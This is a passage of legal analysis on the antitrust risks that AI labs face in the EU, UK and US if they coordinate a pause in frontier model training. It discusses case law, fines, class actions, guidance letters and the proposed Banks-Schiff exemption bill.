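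The UK's Chapter I prohibition, in the Competition Act 1998, once covered only agreements implemented in the UK. Since January 2025 it has also covered agreements likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade there.

Labs could not easily leave Europe out of a pause, because a model that nobody has trained cannot be released anywhere. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow US antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about certain threats. Even if Congress passed it, the Commission and the CMA could still pursue those companies for sharing that information. So could the national competition authorities of the 27 EU countries, which also enforce Article 101.

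### Talks that fall short of an agreement

Article 101 and Chapter I cover concerted practices as well as agreements. Companies engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, even if they promise each other nothing. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), five mobile operators had met once and discussed what they paid their dealers. The Court held that a single meeting can be enough. The Court also presumes that companies that stay in the market use what they learn from their rivals, unless the companies prove otherwise.

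This makes the talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google riskier in the EU than in California. If one of them mentioned when its next training run would start, the Commission could presume that the others took that date into account. Musk has proposed that labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Such testing would show each lab what its rivals were about to sell, so the labs would need outside testers or strict separation between testers and product teams.

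The public statements of September are weaker evidence. In its second *Wood Pulp* judgment, in 1993, the Court held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. The Commission may still investigate public announcements. In 2016, 14 container shipping lines promised to change how they announced intended price rises, because the Commission suspected that they were signalling to one another. They paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

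The labs can also point to EU law to explain separate delays. All four defendants in the September class action have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires each company to judge whether its own model's risks are acceptable. But they could not claim that the law compelled them to pause together. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, the lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before release.

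### Restriction by object

Article 101's examples of forbidden agreements include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and Chapter I uses the same phrase. A joint pause limits technical development almost by definition.

A competition authority would prefer to treat a pause agreement as a restriction by object, because it would then not have to prove the agreement's effects. The Court of Justice keeps this category fairly narrow. In *Cartes Bancaires* (2014), it required a sufficient degree of harm to competition, which judges assess from the agreement's terms, aims and context. Labs could argue that a pause after a failed safety test is too unfamiliar for anyone to presume harm.

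An agreement can be a restriction by object even if its motive is good. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Irish beef processors had too much capacity and planned to cut it by a quarter, with those that stayed in business paying the others to leave. The government had supported a reduction, and the processors said they were rescuing their industry, but the Court still found a restriction by object. Since *European Superleague* (2023), companies also cannot defend such a restriction as a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate public aim. They have to rely on the exemption in Article 101(3), which has stricter conditions.

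A signed promise to stop training until a certain date would probably be a restriction by object. A shared safety test that sometimes delays a release might not be, and the authority would then have to show how the delay affected the market.

### The car emissions decision

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) systems can remove much of this pollution by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

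Engineers from Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche met regularly to discuss systems that clean exhaust with AdBlue. Between June 2009 and October 2014, the companies coordinated the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could drive between refills, and exchanged estimates of average AdBlue consumption. This gave each company less reason to fear that a rival's cars would clean their exhaust much better than the law required. According to Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*, the coordination postponed cleaning techniques.

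The Commission's inquiry began in 2017. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, the Commission's formal objections of April 2019 covered conduct going back to 2006 and included particle filters for petrol cars. The final decision of 8 July 2021 left out the earlier years and the filters. By then the companies had acknowledged the cartel and agreed to settle. DieselNet notes that this was the first EU cartel decision based solely on technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers.

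| Company | Reductions for cooperation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler | Full immunity for revealing the cartel | None |
| Volkswagen, including Audi and Porsche | 45% for leniency and 10% for settling | €502 million |
| BMW | 10% for settling | €373 million |

Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). The Commission cut every fine by 20% because its theory was new. AI labs are unlikely to get the same discount, since the decision has been public for years.

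The labs would reply that the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, while a pause would hold back one that might endanger it. According to Clubic, Zuckerberg made a similar distinction between giving up on better cars and refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. The distinction is morally strong, but it helps the labs less in arguing that they did not restrict competition, because customers lose a choice in both cases and Article 101 makes no exception for dangerous technology. The labs would have to use the distinction to argue for an exemption.

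### What the carmakers could lawfully do together

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department sent the carmakers a letter about the rest of their cooperation on SCR systems. The letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) lists eight activities that officials saw no reason to investigate further. Six have fairly close equivalents in AI.

| What the carmakers did | Why officials accepted it | A comparable step for labs |
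|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company set it up for its own cars | Shared testing software that each lab runs on its own models |
| Focused joint development on one type of SCR system | Each stayed free to develop and sell other technologies | Joint research on one safety technique |
| Prepared common specifications for parts | These were minimum requirements that each company could exceed | Minimum safety requirements that any lab may exceed |
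| Discussed warnings to refill the tank | Drivers would hardly choose a car for its warnings, and common ones helped those who switched | A common format for incident warnings |
| Planned a supply network for AdBlue | They shared data on demand only in anonymous, combined form | Pooled figures on security incidents |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | They only tried to influence legislation | A joint proposal for an AI law |

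In each case the carmakers remained free to build a better car. Labs that accept a cap on training give up the equivalent freedom, so the letter supports joint safety work much more than it supports a pause. The letter also gives only the department's view and is not a Commission decision.

### The vehicle recycling cartel

The EU and the UK can both fine companies for the same conduct, as they did in a second car cartel. On 1 April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association about €458 million over the recycling of old vehicles. On the same day the CMA fined carmakers and two trade associations about £78 million. Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, had reported the cartel and again paid nothing.

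The carmakers had agreed not to pay the companies that dismantle old cars. They also agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled, or how much recycled material new cars contained, to avoid competing on these points. The agreements lasted about 15 years.

Labs could make a similar agreement with good intentions. For example, they might agree not to advertise any model as safer than a rival's because they think such claims mislead the public. Customers who want the safest model would then have less information to choose by, as drivers who wanted the greenest car did. An organisation that helps run a cartel can be liable along with its members, so the Frontier Model Forum and any standards body the labs set up could also risk fines like those on the associations.

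### The four conditions for an exemption

An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). UK law has the same conditions. The companies must prove all four, and they seldom succeed when the agreement is a restriction by object.

**The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress.** Labs could point to better safeguards and fewer attacks, but they would need evidence of how likely and how large these benefits are. A general fear of catastrophe is unlikely to be enough, though tying the pause to a published test would give them something to measure.

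**Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit.** The Commission first considers the customers whom an agreement harms. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also count some benefits to society, but only the share those customers receive. In an invented example, 50 million European subscribers each lose €10 because of a pause, and safer AI is worth €2 to each of the EU's 450 million people. Society gains €900 million and the subscribers lose €500 million. But the subscribers' share of the gain is only €100 million, so the pause fails the condition.

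**The restriction must be indispensable.** The labs' best argument is that none of them can pause alone without losing ground to the others, and under the guidelines such a first-mover disadvantage can sometimes make an agreement necessary. OpenAI's unilateral pauses make that argument harder to prove. A lab would also have to explain why the pause had to last six months if three would have been enough.

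**The agreement must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.** Labs that paused could still compete on price and on their existing models, and Meta and the French developer Mistral might keep developing new ones. The condition becomes harder to meet as more developers join, but a pause probably only works if most of them do.

The most encouraging precedent for the labs is the Commission's 1999 exemption of an agreement among washing machine manufacturers with more than 90% of European sales, who promised to stop making and importing their least efficient machines. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the added cost to buyers, and it counted benefits to people other than the buyers. That approach is more generous than the 2023 guidelines. A pause would also be harder to justify because the labs would be withholding their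 best products rather than their worst, and because the value of preventing a disaster is much harder to calculate than electricity savings.

### Can anyone approve a pause in advance?

Until the EU abolished the system in 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an individual exemption. Now they have to assess their agreements themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, concludes that Europe has no waiver to grant, which is right in practice. The Commission can declare, on its own initiative and in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, but it apparently never has.

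The 2023 guidelines contain a safe harbour for sustainability standards, which Constantin calls the only one of its kind for standards among competitors. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so labs could argue that it covers AI safety, but they would struggle to meet the safe harbour's conditions. Companies must remain free not to adopt the standard, which defeats the purpose of a binding pause. The standard must also either cause no significant rise in prices or fall in quality, or cover only companies that together hold no more than 20% of the market. Four leading developers would probably exceed 20%, and a regulator could see a long delay as a loss of quality. The guidelines' general chapter on standards is a better basis for common safety tests, as long as participation is open and nobody has to comply.

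Labs can also ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter on a new legal question, which a pause raises. The Commission does not normally fine companies that rely on such a letter in good faith, but the letter doesn't bind courts. The Commission's first two letters under the present rules, in July 2025, concerned electric equipment for ports and patent licences for carmakers. During the pandemic it sent a comfort letter to makers of generic medicines, though those companies wanted to coordinate to increase production.

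The CMA is more generous towards climate agreements. Its 2023 guidance on green agreements lets companies that want to fight climate change count the benefits to everyone in the UK, not only to their own customers. The hypothetical pause above would pass that test, because €900 million exceeds €500 million. The CMA also promises in the guidance not to fine companies that consulted it openly and heard no objection. But the guidance covers environmental agreements and not wider social aims, so AI safety doesn't qualify. The CMA could extend the same approach to AI.

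The closest European equivalent of the waiver that Amodei wants is the UK business secretary's power to exclude an agreement from Chapter I for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The government used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. An exclusion for AI labs would protect them from Chapter I but not from Article 101.

### What European officials said in 2026

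On 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she also promised closer cooperation on safety with the UK, Canada and other like-minded countries.

Her competition officials seem to see the matter differently. The next day, the EU's top antitrust enforcer said that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to the headline of Perlman (2026), *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. If competition makes AI safer, a pause that suspends competition needs a very good justification.

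When asked, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said he knew of no contact from Anthropic about the slowdown and stressed that companies are legally obliged to follow the EU's AI rules, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In these exchanges, the Commission neither announced nor ruled out a competition case.

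The CMA does not appear to have commented on the slowdown. Its discussion paper on AI agents raises concerns about collusion, but only between the agents themselves, according to National Law Review's *AI and Consumer Markets*.

The Commission could fine labs for a joint pause despite von der Leyen's speech. In 2001, after mad cow disease had cut demand for beef, French farmers and slaughterhouses agreed on minimum prices and a temporary halt to imports. The French agriculture minister had encouraged them. The Commission still fined them in 2003, but reduced the fines by 60% because of the circumstances. Labs that paused at a politician's request could hope for a similar reduction.

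The Commission seems unlikely to open a case over the September statements alone, and not very likely to challenge a short, published pause with clear safety terms. A complaint from a European developer such as Mistral could change that, particularly if the labs' standard kept it out of the market. Huijts similarly suggests that labs may be able to discuss common safety standards if these do not prevent newcomers from entering or growing. American regulators' files could also reach Europe, because in 2024 the Commission, the CMA, the FTC and the Justice Department agreed to share information on AI competition, according to The Independent's *UK competition regulator signs AI agreement with EU and US counterparts*.

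### Fines and leniency

The 10% ceiling on fines applies to the worldwide turnover of the whole group. Google's group, Alphabet, had a turnover of more than $400 billion in 2025, so each authority could fine it up to about $40 billion. Actual fines are usually well below the ceiling.

To calculate a fine, the Commission starts with a company's yearly sales in the European Economic Area of the goods or services that the cartel directly or indirectly affected. It takes up to 30% of that figure and multiplies it by the length of the cartel in years. For agreements that fix prices, share markets or limit output, it adds an entry fee of 15% to 25% of those yearly sales, regardless of how long the agreement lasted.

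Suppose a lab sells €2 billion a year in Europe, and the Commission applies 16% at both stages. A six-month pause would lead to a fine of €480 million, made up of €160 million for duration and a €320 million entry fee. A one-month pause would still lead to a fine of about €347 million, because the entry fee is the same however short the pause is. Labs would argue, as in the US, that sales of their existing models are unrelated to the delayed one, but the Commission could rely on the words "directly or indirectly" to disagree.

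The Commission gave Daimler immunity for a cartel over technical development, whereas American leniency is untested for such cartels. A lab in a secret pause therefore has a clearer reason to report it to the Commission than to the American authorities. Later applicants to the Commission can have their fines cut by up to 50% if they provide valuable evidence. For protection in the UK, a lab must apply separately to the CMA. The Commission's leniency programme is for secret cartels, so it offers little to the parties to a published pause.

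The Commission took four years over the car emissions case, but it can order companies to stop suspected conduct immediately if serious and irreparable harm to competition is likely. It used this power against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019, for the first time in 18 years. The CMA has a similar power.

### Damages and British class actions

Customers in the EU can sue for full compensation with interest, but not for treble damages. A Commission decision proves the infringement in national courts, and EU rules presume that a cartel caused harm. Claimants must still prove how much harm it caused, which is as difficult for a delayed model as it is in the US. People who subscribed through an app store can claim more easily than in the US, because EU rules also let indirect purchasers sue.

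A company that received immunity generally owes damages only to its own direct and indirect customers, unless other victims cannot get full compensation elsewhere. The other cartel members are jointly and severally liable, but unlike American defendants, each can recover a share of what it pays from the rest.

The UK has the system closest to American class actions. Since 2015, the Competition Appeal Tribunal has been able to let one representative sue for everyone in the country who suffered the same kind of loss, except those who opt out. In *Mastercard v Merricks* (2020), a case about card fees brought on behalf of about 46 million people, the Supreme Court held that the tribunal should not block a class action merely because the loss is hard to calculate. That ruling would help subscribers suing over a pause. The tribunal can also award a total for the whole class without working out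 each person's loss.

Such a case may not end in a large payment. Walter Merricks claimed about £14 billion and settled for £200 million. But in October 2025 the tribunal found that Apple had overcharged users of its App Store, with damages of up to £1.5 billion. If 5 million British subscribers each lost £10 because of a pause, they could claim £50 million plus interest. The losing side normally pays the winner's costs, which makes speculative suits less attractive than in the US. The representative can sue without waiting for a CMA decision, but would then have to prove the infringement as well as the loss.

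### The British cartel offence

EU law has no prison sentences for cartels, but the UK's Enterprise Act 2002 does. An individual commits an offence by agreeing that at least two competing companies will fix prices, share customers, rig bids, or limit production or supply in the UK. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and an unlimited fine. Since 2014, prosecutors have not had to prove dishonesty.

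The words "limit supply" could cover chief executives who agree that none of their companies will release a new model in Britain for six months. Meeting in California would not exempt them if someone carries out at least part of the agreement in the UK.

Openness protects executives far better in the UK than under the Sherman Act. They commit no offence if, before carrying out the agreement, the companies arrange to publish the parties' names, the products involved and a description of the arrangement in an official gazette. The description must be clear enough for readers to see why the arrangement might otherwise be criminal. Executives also commit no offence if customers receive the same information before they buy. An executive also has a defence if he did not intend to hide the arrangement from customers or the CMA, or if, before making the agreement, he took reasonable steps to have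 it disclosed to lawyers for advice.

Labs that already want to publish their pause can therefore remove most of this risk with an inexpensive notice. The notice must cover everything the labs agree, since a secret understanding about prices would remain criminal. Even with a notice, they could still face a fine or damages under Chapter I. Prosecutors have won only a handful of convictions since 2003, apparently none under the post-2014 version of the offence.

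### European and American exposure compared

| | EU and UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent for a pause | The 2021 car emissions decision | No court ruling on a joint pause |
| What the challenger must prove | An agreement or a concerted practice, which can consist of one exchange of information | An agreement; for the FTC, sometimes only an invitation |
| Safety as a defence | Possible under four conditions, which the companies must prove | Courts may refuse to consider it |
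| Fines on companies | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover from each authority, without a criminal trial | Only after a criminal conviction under the Sherman Act; civil penalties under some state laws |
| Prison | None under EU law; up to five years in the UK, but not for a properly published agreement | Up to ten years, with no exception for published agreements |
| Private damages | Actual loss plus interest | Treble damages |
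| Indirect purchasers | Can claim | Generally cannot claim under federal law |
| Leniency for delaying technology | Daimler received it in 2021 | Untested |
| Approval in advance | Guidance letters; in the UK, a government exclusion | Business review letters; otherwise an act of Congress |
| Cases over the slowdown by late November 2026 | None known | The subscribers' proposed class action |

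## How to reduce the exposure before signing

Labs can lower their US legal risk before signing a joint pause agreement, but most of the available steps protect them from only some possible challengers. For example, a reassuring letter from the Justice Department does not stop a subscriber from suing. The options below are ordered from least to most protective of an agreement among rivals. None of them binds the European Commission or the CMA, which have their own procedures.

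### Deciding alone

Section 1 does not cover a lab that decides by itself to stop, even if the lab announces its policy in advance. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court allowed a soap maker to announce that it would not supply dealers who cut its prices, because it had made that choice independently. A lab can likewise announce that it will not release any model that fails a certain test. It should not add that it will wait if its rivals wait, because the FTC could call that an invitation to collude.

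A lab that decides alone to pause may lose customers to a lab that carries on. Deciding alone also doesn't help a lab that thinks a pause only works if everyone joins.

Good records make it easier for a developer to prove that it decided independently. Suppose a model fails a test for biological weapons on 3 March and the board votes on 5 March to delay it. A memo written that week, with the test result and the board's reasons, would be more convincing to a judge than an explanation lawyers write two years later. The memo would be less convincing if the head of safety had called a rival on 4 March to ask what it planned to do.

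### Sharing threats but not plans

Labs can exchange some safety information at little legal risk. According to Mondaq, threat indicators, model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques are safer to share than model capabilities, release timing and investment in training.

For ordinary cybersecurity, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further than the agencies' 2014 policy statement because it blocks antitrust claims by private parties as well as by the agencies. It exempts companies from federal and most state antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures. It does not permit exchanges of prices, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning", which would include a training schedule. Congress let the Act lapse for several weeks in 2025 and then renewed it for short periods, so labs should check that it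 is in force. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) finds some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant safety research, but calls for Congress to say so expressly.

Labs share less than the law probably allows. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one, and American labs accuse Chinese competitors of distilling American models. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an antitrust exemption, and the article was written by people who advised the sponsors of a bill to create one. Still, a company lawyer could plausibly forbid a conversation that a court would have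 allowed.

Labs can share sensitive figures more safely by giving them to an outside body that publishes only totals. Until 2023, the agencies' guidance for health care, which other industries followed, protected such surveys if the data were at least three months old, at least five companies contributed and none supplied more than 25% of any figure. Four labs could not have met that standard. With so few contributors, each can subtract its own number from the total and guess much of the rest.

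### Meetings and messages

When labs meet, a lawyer should approve the agenda, attend and keep notes. The labs should send safety staff who have no say over prices or release dates. If someone mentions a launch date anyway, the others should object and leave, and their lawyers should then write to every lab that attended. To withdraw from a conspiracy under *Gypsum*, a company must act inconsistently with the conspiracy's aims and communicate those acts in a way likely to reach the other members, so staying silent is not enough.

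Labs should also keep their messages, even embarrassing ones. In 2023 a judge of the court now hearing the September case found that Google had let employees' chats be deleted automatically during an antitrust suit over its app store. He told the jurors they could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google. The four defendants in the September case must already preserve anything relevant to it.

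These precautions reduce the chance that a stray remark becomes an agreement and give the defence a reliable account of what people said, but they do not stop anyone from suing. They also slow down safety researchers, who may decide that a call to a colleague at another lab is not worth a legal review.

### Letters from the Justice Department and the FTC

Labs with a concrete plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to challenge the plan. The labs must ask before they start the pause. Their request would have to set out who takes part, what triggers the pause, how long it lasts, what the labs tell one another and how a lab can leave. The Department can ask for more information and may decline to give a view.

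A favourable letter makes a prosecution very unlikely. The Department can still change its position, but according to its own regulation, it has never brought a criminal case after such a letter if the companies had disclosed everything. The letter does not bind the FTC, the states or private claimants. A judge in a private case may find the letter's reasoning persuasive, and would at least see that the labs had hidden nothing.

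The procedure has drawbacks. The Department publishes the request with its answer, and usually publishes the supporting documents soon afterwards. If the labs withdraw the request, the Department can keep their documents and use them against the labs. If the Department refuses the request, the labs can hardly go ahead with the pause.

A letter can also take months, although speed depends partly on the Department's priorities. During the pandemic in 2020, it promised to answer urgent requests within seven days, mostly from companies that wanted to supply more medical goods. In 2014 the Department approved a platform for companies to share information about cyberattacks. It does not appear to have approved an agreement to develop a product more slowly.

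The FTC can give an advisory opinion. If the commissioners issue it, they promise not to proceed against a company that disclosed all the facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stops promptly if they withdraw it. An opinion from FTC staff does not bind the commissioners. The FTC normally refuses requests about conduct it is already investigating, or about questions it could answer only after extensive inquiry or testing. Whether a pause makes AI safer may be such a question. States and private claimants can still sue after an opinion, as they can after a review letter.

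Woodward's offer of a meeting suggests that the Department would at least consider a request. Several of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought review letters were well suited to AI safety. One doubted that today's agencies would handle them well.

### The 2026 inquiry into collaborations

General guidance could help labs that do not want to submit a plan. The two agencies had guidelines on collaborations among competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain, and they were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security reports that RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other research groups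 asked for guidance on AI security. The agencies do not appear to have issued any by late November.

The old guidelines would not have protected a pause. Their safety zones, such as the one for collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, never covered the kinds of agreements that courts condemn under the per se rule. New guidelines could state that the agencies will judge a test-triggered pause under the rule of reason. This would be valuable, but only as a statement of how the agencies intend to act.

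### Notifying the government of a joint project

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives labs some protection against private and state claims too. It covers joint ventures for research, including testing and the exchange of research results. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, they owe only actual damages for the conduct they disclosed. In the earlier example, where subscribers lost $120 million, the labs would owe that sum plus interest and the claimants' legal costs, instead of $360 million. A claimant with a frivolous case may have to pay the labs' legal costs.

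The price is small. The agencies publish the members' names and the venture's general aims, and nobody has to approve it.

The Act excludes most of the restrictions that make up a pause. It does not protect an agreement that restricts its members' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to stop them from misusing one another's secrets. It also does not cover limits on selling products that the venture did not develop. The labs could therefore get protection for a joint testing laboratory, but not for promises to stop their own training. Another part of the Act protects standards bodies but not the companies that belong to them, so if the body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google filed a notification, it would not cover the three labs.

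Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow output limits that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, through a transparent process with a time limit and a review. Until then, labs can make the most of existing law by testing together while leaving each lab free to release a model whatever the result. They could file notice of a joint testing venture and ask for a review letter on its rules. This approach gives up the assurance that everyone will stop, which is the main reason for wanting a joint pause.

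### Why official encouragement is not immunity

A president's support alone may not protect labs from antitrust claims. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* hoped that government support would protect them. In the early 1930s, small refiners were selling surplus petrol very cheaply, and federal officials wanted the industry to stabilise the market. A 1933 recovery statute let companies obtain antitrust immunity if the government formally approved their plans. The large oil companies bought up the surplus in 1935 and 1936 without that approval, and the Supreme Court had struck down the statute's system of industry codes by the middle of 1935.

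In 1940 the Court upheld the convictions of twelve companies and five individuals. Tacit approval by officials did not protect them, because Congress had specified exactly how companies could get immunity.

The same reasoning applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Hiring an auditor does not reduce output, so the accord itself carries little antitrust risk. But if the labs later agreed to delay their models and cited the accord as their authority, they would be slightly worse off than the oil companies, because no statute offers immunity to the accord's signatories.

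The president could tell the Justice Department not to sue over such a pause, but he could not stop others from suing. Official statements help somewhat more against criminal charges. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company accused of illegal dumping could try to show that the government's regulations had misled it about the law. General praise for safety commitments is unlikely to support that defense.

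### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Developers might reduce their exposure by using Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement when conditions may directly threaten national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must consult the chairman of the FTC and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Section 708 has no expiry date, unlike many of the Act's other powers, which Congress has to renew periodically.

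Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The defence works against every US challenger, but the companies must prove that they kept to the agreement's terms. They lose it if the claimant shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks, drugs and other medical goods. The final agreement came about three months after the first public meeting. Like most earlier agreements, it was meant to increase supply. Nothing in Section 708 plainly rules out an agreement to delay a dangerous product, but an opponent would argue that Congress passed the Act to help industry produce.

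Labs cannot start the Section 708 procedure themselves. A federal agency would have to sponsor the agreement, and the labs would have to meet under official supervision and keep full records. The government would in effect decide the terms, which gives courts good reason to trust the result but means labs could not use the procedure under an administration that opposes a pause. A president could use Section 708 to protect labs that paused under the White House accord.

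### The Banks-Schiff bill

The exemption that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed covers more than the exchange of information about threats. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), rivals could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. Their exclusive purpose would have to be to reduce one of six security risks:

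- theft, copying or misuse of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, if it significantly threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of human control over an AI system
- self-improvement by AI that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

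Under the bill, the labs would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction before a delay starts, but they would not have to wait for an answer. The Justice Department would have to keep the notice confidential and could use it only to seek an injunction, so the bill could protect a pause the public did not know about.

The exemption would protect labs from antitrust suits by the Justice Department, the FTC and private claimants, and from most state antitrust law. But the labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively for the exempted purpose, with only an insubstantial part of what they did serving another aim. A judge could seldom decide this from the complaint alone, so subscribers who sued might still get to see the labs' internal messages. Amodei's remark about not sacrificing commercial advantage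 would make an exclusive purpose harder to prove. Even if the labs proved it, the attorney general could stop a pause that was likely to increase the overall security risk, for example because it would let a Chinese developer catch up.

A gap in the bill's drafting should worry startups. The bill excludes price fixing, dividing markets and boycotts from its protection for sharing information, but this exclusion does not mention agreed delays. The bill also does not expressly restrict labs to limiting their own models. Four labs that persuaded cloud companies to refuse chips to a startup might therefore claim the exemption, though they would have to prove that they had no significant commercial aim.

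The proposal has changed on its way through Congress. In June, Representative Bob Latta offered a version for the House defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It required notice to the FTC as well, and would have removed the protection if either agency determined that the labs were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. On 13 July, Schiff and Banks submitted their own amendment to the Senate's defence bill, which was held for possible later action, according to that day's Congressional Record. Both amendments covered exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate a delay, but only the separate bill of 23 July expressly covers an agreement to delay.

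The bill's sponsors presented it differently. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) stresses Chinese espionage, while the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) says explicitly that companies could delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models. Google supports the bill, as does Gail Slater, the Antitrust Division's former head, who called the exemption "well crafted".

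Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in her headline suggests that they later lost it in negotiations. The final bill was still under negotiation around 10 November, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups 'Urge' Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*, so senators could in principle restore the exemption.

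The separate House bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) had recorded no further action by late August. Neither chamber is known to have voted on it since. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats will control.

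### Is a waiver a good idea?

Felstead, like Amodei, wants only narrow protection, and thinks legal uncertainty can deter labs even from cooperation that a court would probably allow. Just Security adds that a lab under competitive pressure has less time to test its models. For instance, several labs might be willing to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release, but only if the others did the same. Agency guidance would not remove the legal uncertainty, because it does not bind private claimants.

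Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, answers that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, told The Verge that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. David Sacks sees the request as a pretext for a cartel. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted also opposed an exemption. One feared that technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, which seems a reasonable fear in AI.

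OpenAI's Chris Lehane partly agrees with the critics, in that he sees no need for a waiver for the labs' current talks. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also thinks labs have more room for safety work than the debate suggests.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people use the word "waiver" for protection of very different things. Kanter and Lehane are probably right that labs can share test methods and warnings without a waiver, but that does not settle whether labs may agree to stop training. According to Koenig, AI companies were seeking protection for that kind of agreement by October. Khan's answer is also incomplete. A law against dangerous products can punish a lab after it releases one, but it does not help a careful lab that fears losing customers to a careless competitor.

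We think the critics have the better argument against letting labs write the terms of their own exemption. The best argument for the Banks-Schiff approach is that labs could use it quickly when a model failed a test, while a regulator might take years to set up. The bill would be easier to defend if labs had to publish their notice, pause only their own models, and end the pause after a fixed period unless the government agreed to extend it.

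### A legal duty to pause

A lab gets the strongest protection from a law or order that compels it to stop, because companies that each obey a valid legal duty are not conspiring. In June 2026, for example, federal export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Customers lost a product because Anthropic was complying with those controls, not because it had conspired with anyone.

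In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI could safely agree to that request on its own. If OpenAI and Google had promised each other to comply with it, they could not have defended their agreement by claiming that the request was a legal duty.

A state can also impose limits. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that kept raisins off the market to support their price, because the Sherman Act does not restrain states. But in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court refused to protect a California system in which wine producers set resale prices and the state merely enforced them. To shield companies, the state must adopt a clear policy of displacing competition and actively supervise what they do. A law that required labs to follow whatever limits their own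 standards body chose would probably fail this test.

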